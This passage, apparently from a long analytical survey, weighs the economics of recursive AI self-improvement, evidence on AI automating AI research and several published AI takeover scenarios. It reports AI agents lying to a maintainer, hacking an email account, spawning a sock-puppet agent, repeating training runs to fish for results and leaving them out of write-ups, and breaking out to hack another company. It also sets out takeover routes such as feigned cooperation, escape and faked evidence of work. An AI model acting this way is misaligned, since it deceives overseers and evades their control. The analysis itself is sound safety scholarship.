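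Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this and the advantage from earlier wins explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Inventing the computer mouse did not improve Engelbart's brain, but an AI that discovers a better learning algorithm might use it to make the next discovery. He also noted that many people can share a good design, while an AI that seizes poorly defended computers can keep other AIs off them. Hanson replied that he could not see why AIs would have a greater cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

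Engelbart is only one case, and his team never automated the research itself, so his failure is weak evidence about a project that does. It is better evidence about funding. The team had brilliant ideas but could not raise the money it needed to continue, which is a small example of intelligence failing to bring power.

How much knowledge leaks between AI companies is still unclear. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, study its research from the inside. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. It seems to think that competitors could use what it knows, as Hanson would expect, but also that it can keep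 that knowledge from them, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture.

### When does research speed itself up?

Economists have a standard way to write down the loop. It comes from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of the software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues define A by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. The computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by this definition A rose 700-fold.

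E is research effort. If the exponent λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because some of them duplicate others' work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as the software improves.

With human researchers, E grows only when someone hires more people. If AI does the research instead, and software that is twice as good can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, then E rises in proportion to A, so dA/dt is proportional to A^(1−β+λ). Dividing by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β). As A increases, the growth rate rises if λ exceeds β and falls if β exceeds λ.

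Take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so it rises by about 7 percent. With β = 0.7 the factor is 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 7 percent. If the two exponents are equal, growth stays exponential at a constant rate. (This is a stricter test than the one for the reactor, where any k above 1 gives exponential growth.)

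In the first example, growth accelerates slowly. The software must double ten times, a thousandfold improvement, for its growth rate to double. If the first doubling takes a year, the formula reaches infinity after about fifteen years, or in under three and a half if λ is 0.5 above β. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so growth would hit some limit first. But λ > β is not nearly enough for the strong form, because an explosion within weeks also needs either a wide gap between the exponents or software that is already doubling very quickly when the loop closes.

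In industries from farming to semiconductors, ideas have become harder to find, and steady progress has required more and more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of software and AI algorithms also find no self-sustaining acceleration unless AI feeds back into the research. They conclude that Good was mistaken to say there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. A laboratory could automate all its researchers and still make slower progress if the difficulty of finding ideas grew faster than its software improved.

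They also tried to estimate how strong the loop is now. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The acceleration can sustain itself only if one more point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is about 9 percent, and they think the figure has been rising. The estimate relies on reported speed-ups among AI engineers, which are limited evidence.

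The step where E rises in proportion to A also relies on the assumption that extra copies of an AI researcher can do the work that remains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better software: the same chips can run more AI labour, and AI can take over tasks that only humans could do before. The paper treats research tasks as complements, meaning that a shortage of one limits what the others can achieve. If AI writes the code in minutes but a person still has to choose which question to ask, ten thousand more copies will spend most of their time waiting for that person.

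Cunningham and colleagues point out that the self-improvement loop requires only that AI get better at finding better algorithms. That skill could improve very quickly while the broader abilities that matter in the economy lag behind. This gap matters more for power than for growth. An AI that was superb at training its successors would not necessarily be able to run a factory or win a general's support.

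### Computing power for experiments

The model so far lets an AI improve itself by thought alone. In practice, AI researchers find out whether an idea works by using it to train an AI, which takes chips. Whether extra thinking can make up for missing chips depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Enough thinking can make up for a shortage of chips if σ is above 1, but not if it is below 1.

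Suppose σ is 0.5, computing power stays fixed, and research labour and computing power start out equally important. Ten times as much labour then yields about 1.8 times the effective research effort, and a hundred times as much yields 1.98 times. No amount of labour can double it. If σ is 1 or higher, there is no such limit.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when the loop leads to explosive growth if hardware stays fixed. If σ is above 1, the earlier condition still holds, and growth explodes when λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, growth explodes only when β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. But if β were negative, a fixed team of human researchers would also have produced an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, so they think whether an explosion can happen depends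 almost entirely on σ.

To estimate σ, they collected 27 yearly observations of staff, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over that period. If the companies responded by buying much more computing power per employee, the two probably replace each other easily. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion.

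But a research experiment in 2024 was much bigger than one in 2014, so Whitfill and Wu re-estimated σ using the number of experiments near the size of the leading models that a company could run, instead of its raw computing power. The new estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

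The same history produced both answers because the price of the input fell in one version and rose in the other. A unit of computing power became cheaper, while the cost of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages. In both versions, the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. That suggests the input is a good replacement for staff if its price is falling, but that the companies could not do without it if its price is rising.

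The data are not enough to tell which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had better figures for the version based on raw computing power, but if it were correct, allowing for the size of the leading models should not have changed the estimate, and it changed completely. For the version with frontier experiments, they had one reported ratio of research to training computing, for OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if it did.

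It would help to have evidence on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. If a researcher can test an idea at a thousandth of full size and trust the result, the cost of frontier experiments matters less. If AI became better than people at using small experiments to predict the results of large ones, intelligence would be replacing computing power. But some algorithms may show their value only at large scale, and those would still have to be tested in large runs.

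Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, is more optimistic about fast growth. Its report *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) projects that once AI matches the research effort of all human researchers, AI research effort could keep growing at least 25-fold a year, compared with less than 5 percent for human effort. The 25-fold figure is the product of a tenfold yearly gain in how efficiently AI runs and a 2.5-fold yearly increase in the hardware to run it. On this basis, the report forecasts a century of technological progress within a decade.

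This conflicts less with Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate than it seems to, because they held hardware fixed and Forethought did not. Most of the tenfold efficiency gain comes from training runs that use about 4.5 times as much computing power each year. Without new hardware, only a roughly threefold yearly improvement in algorithms would remain, or perhaps ninefold with improvements made after the main training run, which is still fast. But the 25-fold figure depends on people continuing to pay for chips and power stations. It also measures research effort, which leads to discoveries only as quickly as experiments allow.

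### What AI can do in an AI laboratory

By late 2026 AI was doing a good deal of this research, so the argument no longer has to rely on evolution and Engelbart. The results depend heavily on the kind of work.

AI does best where a computer can check the answer. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original results showed this horizon doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated those results with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The doubling time is more certain than the exact horizons. *Robustness check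 of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A consistent error in those times, as large as the typical difference between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A laboratory needs judgment to decide what to work on next. Judgment is harder to test, and AI did worse at it. In the same update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports that the models also scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did.

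OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the daily work of the company's researchers to estimate how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so these rates don't measure the share of all research AI could do. Even so, success rates that at least doubled in seven months are impressive, especially if researchers handed over harder work as they came to trust the agents more.

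Two experiments tested AI on something closer to a whole research project. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe the research group Epoch AI's test of whether AI could match a recent human invention without having seen it. The invention was a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 a strong existing method and 3,000 hours of chip time each, but no internet access, and told them to develop something better.

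On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain, apparently by adapting methods it already knew. Its version made training much slower, and after correcting for that, Epoch credited it with 15 percent. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance made a useless method look good. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol left them out of its write-up. A laboratory that used such results would need people to check them, which would use up some of the time that AI saves.

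Epoch also tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the human paper. They did not match it either, so the difficulty was in carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished human research papers, then asked the researchers who had written those papers to review the agents' versions. On a scale from 1 to 6, one agent paper got a 2 and the other a 1. The reviewers complained of odd experiments, prose they could barely follow and a lack of novelty. One agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewers may have been harsh, because they had answered the same questions themselves and knew that a machine had written the papers.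 Still, the researchers surveyed for the study had also expected failure. Their median estimate was a 30 percent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

One invention and two papers are a small sample, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have. For now, though, the evidence fits the idea that AI has made some research tasks take very little effort while people still have to do others. How much this speeds up research overall depends on how much the remaining human tasks slow the rest.

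### Has progress already sped up?

Speeding up a researcher does not always speed up the laboratory, so METR measured both. In its pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers spent eight hours trying to make a training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older model Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This result compares one AI model with another, rather than with no AI, on a task where progress is easy to measure.

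To study Anthropic as a whole, METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside the laboratory, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data, including results from unreleased models. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

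It also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. That would be important evidence against the economists, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

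Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks the result rules out the most pessimistic view of computing power as a bottleneck. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he reasons that progress roughly doubled when labour grew faster, even though the growth of computing power did not speed up. If σ were close to zero, the extra labour should have made almost no difference. He adds that computing power could still become a bottleneck later, which he always considered the more plausible version of the objection, and that an intelligence explosion is "far from inevitable".

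Others doubt that the labour explains so much of the acceleration. A company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they suddenly have more ideas to test, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic probably did so. In the formula he uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. Counting the extra chips brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, but training compute is separate from the computing power used for experiments, so both could be right. If Tadepalli is right, Davidson's argument against a low σ is much weaker, because labour and computing power rose together.

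Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress never accelerated after that. A year's worth of improvement would then take four to six months. This is much too slow for the strong form, but it would give governments and competitors less time to respond, and the middle form depends on that time. Tadepalli concludes that if progress needs chips for experiments as well as clever researchers, a government could slow the loop by limiting chips.

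## How takeover scenarios use the belief

Even a fast intelligence explosion would only produce a very capable program running on someone else's computers. Takeover scenarios describe how one AI, or many, could go from there to having more power than humanity. Most writers offer the details as illustrations rather than exact predictions, but the details show which form of the conversion claim a writer relies on. If the AI in a scenario needs money, a factory or a general's help, a reader can ask who would supply it and how long that would take.

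### Bostrom's superpowers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known takeover scenario. It starts from six "cognitive superpowers": improving one's own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, researching technology and earning money. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading guide to the chapter, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of the world. An AI that could outwit any single security expert would have the hacking superpower only if it could also beat all the experts together, with all their tools.

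The story has four phases. In the pre-criticality phase, researchers build a "seed AI" that gets better at helping them improve it. In the recursive self-improvement phase, the AI does most of that work alone, an intelligence explosion follows, and the AI may develop whichever superpowers it still lacks. In the covert preparation phase, it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be cooperative and, if necessary, escapes from human control. The overt implementation phase begins when the AI is strong enough to stop hiding.

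Until the AI escapes, its developers supply the chips, the electricity and the freedom to keep improving. After that it needs people it can deceive or pay, computers with poor security, and eventually equipment that acts on the physical world. It has to obtain most of this during covert preparation, the least detailed part of the scenario. The superpower is defined as planning better than the rest of the world combined, so an AI that had it would presumably find a way, but the definition does little to explain how an AI would acquire that ability.

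Bostrom considered takeoffs lasting from minutes to decades, and thought an explosive one was more likely than a slow one. The scenario depends on the strong form of the conversion claim if self-improvement takes days, while the middle form is enough if it takes years. But a process that takes years also gives rivals years to notice it.

Bostrom calls the AI's eventual lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning an advantage in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Readers of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a guide to the chapter on this idea, argued in the comments about whether anyone has ever had one. One suggested the Spanish in sixteenth-century America, where a few hundred men under Cortés, and later under Pizarro, defeated empires of millions. Others answered that the Spanish had help from European diseases and large numbers of local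 rebels. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* project, replied that an AI could find allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow in charge at the end. On this account the Spanish conquests can still serve as a precedent, but the AI's power depends partly on allies, so the example supports the middle form of the belief better than the strong one.

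Paul Christiano, a researcher who later led alignment work at OpenAI, considered what would happen if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 1,000 times as productive. It would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even a 10,000-fold gain would give it only about an eighth of world output at the time. He thought governments would be much more likely to confiscate such a firm's assets than to let it steal everyone else's. A very fast and surprising jump in ability could change this, but without one, he wrote, "I don't see much reason to think of AI as exceptional".

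### The nanotechnology story

Bostrom's AI needs some way to act on the physical world, and Yudkowsky described one in a 2013 story similar to the one in his 2006 chapter. The AI orders custom molecules and soon has its own nanotechnology, meaning machines the size of molecules, after which it no longer depends on human factories.

The AI needs only a little money, a supplier that accepts the order, a courier, and perhaps a person who follows instructions without asking many questions. All of these already exist, and a customer can get them without having power in any usual sense. The hard part is knowing what to order. The AI would have to work out how molecules that nobody has ever made will behave together, and get it right after very few trials, because each failed order wastes days.

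This is the clearest example of the strong form. It has some support from biology, where calculation has replaced much laboratory work. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), MIRI's introduction to AI risk, points out that AI spent little or no time at the level of human experts in predicting protein structures before vastly surpassing them. But the programs that did this learned from structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. No such data exist for machines that nobody has built, so the AI would have to run its own experiments or calculate the answer from physics alone.

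### Numbers instead of genius

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He assumed for the sake of argument that the AIs wanted to do this and would cooperate with one another.

His argument starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Using a framework by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10^30 calculations and that running one copy would take 10^14 calculations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. With the same amount, the company that trained the system could run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times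 the number of people in the US armed forces, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population.

The conclusion holds even if these figures are fairly far off. If each copy took ten times as much computing power, the company could still run about 30 million copies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reaches similar numbers based on the computing clusters he expects by about 2027. He describes millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. One million copies at those speeds would do the work of 10 to 100 million people, although Amodei says the physical world may respond too slowly for them to use all that speed.

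In Karnofsky's main scenario, people do most of the work of making AI powerful because it is profitable. Companies run huge numbers of copies, which earn money, do research and spread through the economy, some of them operating robots or weapons. The AIs mostly behave well while they wait for an opportunity, as people do before a revolution. They then need an "AI headquarters", a place where they can run servers and factories without anyone switching them off. They could recruit human allies to rent the property by paying, deceiving or threatening them, or by promising to treat them well later. Or they could use a company's own servers and fake evidence that they were still working for it. They would then use the headquarters to recruit more allies and acquire weapons until they could defeat everyone else.

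Karnofsky accepts that rival companies' AIs might keep one another in check, unless the AIs side with each other against people. He also expects warning signs, though he notes that in revolutions people can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly. Restricting AI to a small part of the world's computers might not be safe either. A single escaped system could rent or hack some of the other computers and copy itself onto them, where it would face little competition from other AIs.

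This argument needs only the middle form, and Karnofsky is unusually open about the inputs, which include chips, money, property and human allies. The weak point is the AIs' headquarters. By his arithmetic, 300 million copies need roughly as much computing power as the training run did, so the AIs would have to hide one of the largest computing sites on Earth. He suggests they could spread out over many sites, or stay on computers whose owners believe everything is normal. That works as long as the owners keep paying for the electricity and don't inspect the computers closely. The AIs' earnings are doubtful too. A trading strategy makes money partly because few people use it, so millions of new traders would not each earn what a good trader earns today.

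### Handing over the means

Karnofsky's AIs eventually have to seize something, but in *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described how people could lose control without any seizure. Machine learning is best at improving whatever people can measure. It is easier to train a system to lower reported crimes than to make people safer, or to raise reported profits than to make a company useful. As such systems take over more work, the figures keep improving while the things people care about slowly get worse, and people find it harder to see what is wrong or do anything about it.

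Christiano also described a more violent ending. Some AI systems might come to seek influence for its own sake, and training would not remove them, because performing well would help them gain influence. Once society could no longer run without these systems, many of them could stop cooperating at once, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared handing work over to AIs to delegating the world's work to 100 billion employees. He argued that people could not later change their minds, because they would have no other way to get the work done and the employees could stop them. By then, the AIs opposing the change would be "almost all of the people doing anything in the world."

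The weak form is enough here. The AIs only have to be useful, and people supply the rest. Objections about factories and permits do little damage to this scenario, since the people who own the factories and grant the permits are the ones handing over control. It is less clear that they would go on doing so for years as the results got worse. (Later writers call a similar process gradual disempowerment.)

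*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, combines this kind of delegation with an intelligence explosion. In their fictional forecast, a leading American company automates its own research in 2027, while China steals one of its models and tries to catch up. The company's staff find evidence that their newest AI is pursuing its own goals. In one ending, they slow down and return to systems they can monitor. In the other, they press on because China is only months behind. The AI designs a successor loyal to it, which becomes the government's trusted adviser. The United States and China both build robots as fast as they can, because each fears the other's army. Once the robots can run the economy without people, the AI kills almost everyone.

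*Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, a summary of an interview with him, gives his reasons for expecting the robots so soon. Governments have converted factories from domestic to military goods in wartime. Superintelligent AI could control the best existing robots as they weld and build, or coach unskilled workers through construction tasks over their phones. The first country to do this would gain an enormous economic and military advantage.

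In *AI 2027*, two frightened governments build factories for the AI, so it doesn't have to capture them. The scenario needs the middle form of the belief, and rivalry between states is the most important input. If the governments trusted each other enough to wait, the AI would have to find another route to power. The comparison with wartime production supports only part of the timetable. Car makers in the Second World War produced tanks and aircraft with experienced workers and largely existing supply chains, whereas a robot economy would need many mines, chip factories and power stations that do not exist yet.

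### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, are far more confident in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that everyone will die if any group "anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques (quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site).

Their illustrative story unfolds more slowly than the one about nanotechnology. An AI called Sable copies itself out of the company that made it, then gets money and recruits people, many of whom do not know what they are helping. It causes a pandemic, and the survivors come to depend on AI and robots to replace lost workers. For much of the story Sable is not vastly more intelligent than people, so the plot depends only on the middle form of the belief. Sable's inputs are much like those on Karnofsky's list.

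*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a stronger claim in its title than its story can support. A plausible story about one AI that wins shows that an AI might win. To conclude that everyone dies, Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that a superintelligence would win wherever anyone built it and whatever defences people had. They argue that it is often easier to predict the winner of a contest than the moves, as when an amateur plays a strong chess program. This is true of chess when both sides start with the same pieces, but a good club player will beat the program if it starts with too few. The conversion claim is about how large a starting disadvantage intelligence can overcome, which can't be learned from an ordinary game of chess. The book's argument no longer depends on an AI winning within weeks, but it does depend on the middle form holding without exceptions.

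Bensinger and colleagues, among them Yudkowsky and Soares, define artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. This definition already includes much of the power needed for a takeover, since a system much better than humanity at war would presumably defeat it. But as with the broad definition of intelligence, someone still has to show that a machine with extraordinary skill at mathematics and programming would become a superintelligence in this sense.

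### Christiano's warning in 2026

In November 2026, just after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he began by warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as someone trying to stop the US military. He put the risk over the three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

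In an interview a week later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano estimated a one in three chance of superintelligence within the next year if nobody slowed down, and a risk of takeover in that year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that he put the risk significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions, and that he was speaking as a private citizen. These figures are one expert's judgments and were not calculated from a formula.

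The danger begins with the way companies train AI. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, summarises Christiano and Hinton as saying that this training rewards high scores, which is not the same as helping people, and that AI systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano's 2019 scenario depends on much the same gap between what training rewards and what it is meant to achieve.

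Christiano's example was a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute had tested earlier in the year. To complete its assigned challenge, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The software's maintainer stood in its way, so the agent lied to them, hacked an email account and created a second agent that posed as a user and supported the request. This is limited evidence for the middle form, because the agent lacked a person's cooperation and tried to get it, although influencing one maintainer is far short of influencing an army.

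Training for high scores explains why an AI might resist control but not why it would win, and Christiano relies on other inputs for that. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, describes his scenario as a much larger version of an incident that summer, when OpenAI's agents hacked another company. In the scenario, a group of agents inside an AI company gains control of it and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that depends on the internet and overthrow the US government. In one of the lectures, which Gibbs (2026) covers in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano added that an AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the AI, the government or a technology company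 was causing the trouble.

Nearly all of these inputs already exist, including the company's chips, the internet and long-standing human conflicts, so the scenario doesn't need the years of construction that a robot economy would. It relies on the middle form of the belief, but everything has to happen within 6 to 12 months, including the AI becoming superintelligent. The last step, replacing the government, is the least certain. Confusion could keep a government from acting for a while, but to replace it the AI would need soldiers, officials or machines that carried out its orders.

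### The scenarios compared

| Scenario | Main steps | Inputs besides intelligence | Form it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* (2014) | Self-improvement, secret preparation, open takeover | The developers' chips, people to deceive or pay, physical equipment | Strong if self-improvement takes days, middle if it takes years |
| The nanotechnology story (2013) | Order molecules, build tiny machines, stop depending on people | Money, a supplier, a courier, perhaps a helper, and knowledge that may require experiments | Strong |
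| The argument from numbers (2022) | Multiply, earn money, set up a headquarters, attack | Chips, electricity, property, human allies, cooperation among AIs | Middle |
| *What failure looks like* (2019) | People delegate, lose oversight and cannot reverse it | Companies and governments that keep handing over work | Weak |
| *AI 2027*, the ending without a slowdown (2025) | Automated research, political trust, robot economy, extinction | Rivalry between states, factories, access to government | Middle |
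| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | Escape, money and helpers, pandemic, dependence on AI | Computing power, people, laboratories, robots | Middle for the story, middle without exceptions for the title |
| Christiano's warning (2026) | Control of an AI company, escape, control of infrastructure, overthrow of government | The company's chips, weak security, allies, public confusion | Middle, within about a year |

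### Grace's objections

Every scenario in the table assumes that greater intelligence helps AI a great deal against people who start with nearly every other advantage. Grace (2022) questioned this assumption in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She accepted that someone who starts with more control over the world than another person may well end up with an even larger share. But she knew of no reason to expect, in general, that greater intelligence will let someone overtake a person who starts with more money, allies and social standing.

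She pointed out that elephants do not rule gnats and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Americans with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. Many people who get very rich or famous through their minds, such as comedians and novelists, do so by displaying their talent rather than by using it to make better decisions.

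The usual reply is that humans are too similar in intelligence for such comparisons to reveal much, as with the income studies. Grace doubts that they are so similar. In chess, computers took about four decades to go from amateur level in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997. Bensinger and colleagues cite Go as a counterexample, where AI went from never beating the worst human professionals to never losing to the best within a year. The width of the human range apparently depends on the task and the method. But neither game includes money or allies, so these results don't measure how far intelligence can replace them.

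Like Henrich, Grace attributes human power mainly to shared knowledge, so she thinks people should compare an AI with a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. An AI somewhat more intelligent than a person is therefore unlikely to invent better weapons than a hundred thousand people can. This is a serious objection to the nanotechnology story but a much weaker one to Karnofsky's argument, because 300 million cooperating copies would be a society. Grace also expects AI to absorb existing knowledge and coordinate better than people do, which she thinks may make up for the difference.

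An AI may also lack the rights that let people use what society offers, such as owning property, voting and keeping their wages. Without these rights, its work enriches only its owners. Karnofsky answers that human allies can hold property on its behalf. In *AI 2027* the AI doesn't need to own anything, because the government follows its advice. The researcher Carl Shulman suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that an AI should be at least as politically skilled as effective human politicians. But politicians also have offices, parties and voters, and an AI would have to acquire some equivalent.

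People will have AI tools of their own, so Grace thinks the fair comparison is between an independent AI and a person with the best available tools. The gap may be small for large, slow tasks such as science, where an extra minute spent using the tool matters little. She accepts that an independent AI has some advantages. It can consider the final goal at every step and act without stopping to consult anyone, and developers may not be able to make an equally good tool that has no goals. These advantages would matter most in a fast-moving conflict, which several of the scenarios describe.

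Distrust could also slow AI down, because employers may prefer a slightly worse worker whose motives they understand. Competition is the main reason to doubt that this preference will protect anyone. Gibbs reports that Christiano expects companies to continue even when they recognise problems, because they will reason that someone else will do it if they don't. OpenAI's researchers were still handing work to agents in October 2026, after the agents had misbehaved that summer, which fits his view.

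Grace adds that some tasks leave little room for improvement. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a careful child, and forks are already about as good as they can be. As advertising improves, resistance to it may soon improve too. But she guesses that many tasks leave a lot of room, and in a contest an AI only has to be better than its opponent. That doesn't help the AI if its opponents have equally good AI systems.

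Grace's last objection is that the whole argument seems to apply to corporations too. They pursue goals that differ from the public's, seek power and can do things no individual can, yet they have not taken over the world. One reply is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, resign or talk to a journalist. A company of identical AI copies might have nobody inclined to do any of these things. Grace accepts that such differences may exist, but says the argument for AI risk then has to mention them. She concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

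### Has the field moved?

It is hard to say what the field as a whole believes. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, complains in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* that AI safety has "no standard argument to respond to", and treats Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the closest thing to one. Still, the best-known scenarios have clearly moved towards the middle form. The AI in an earlier scenario needed a week and a few deliveries to take over, but the AIs in later ones need data centers, allies and governments that are in a hurry.

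Part of this is a change in who gets attention. Christiano had already argued in 2014 that only a rapid jump in ability would make AI exceptional. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, Christiano's current picture is very close to the one he might have given in 2016. Christiano did not have to abandon the strong form of the belief, and he has become more alarmed because he now thinks the rapid jump may be close.

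The takeover scenario that Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI describe has changed more than their conclusion. Bensinger and colleagues still expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and still expect human-level AI to lead quickly to superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a post on the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) draw attention to the agents that broke loose at OpenAI in 2026. Those agents worked in groups to get resources and internet access, which is closer to Karnofsky's scenario than to that of a lone genius with a new technology.

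The timelines in takeover scenarios have meanwhile become shorter again. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, and Christiano's scenario could be over within a year. A middle-form takeover that takes months leaves people little more time to respond than the strong form did, but it gives them more places to intervene, such as the AI company's security or its chip supply.

Ege Erdil, a researcher who is more sceptical than Kokotajlo about how fast AI will advance, debated him in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They agreed that even Erdil's forecast calls for a serious plan. Their other main disagreement was about how well AIs would treat people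 after far surpassing them in numbers and cognitive power.

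## What safety researchers chose to work on

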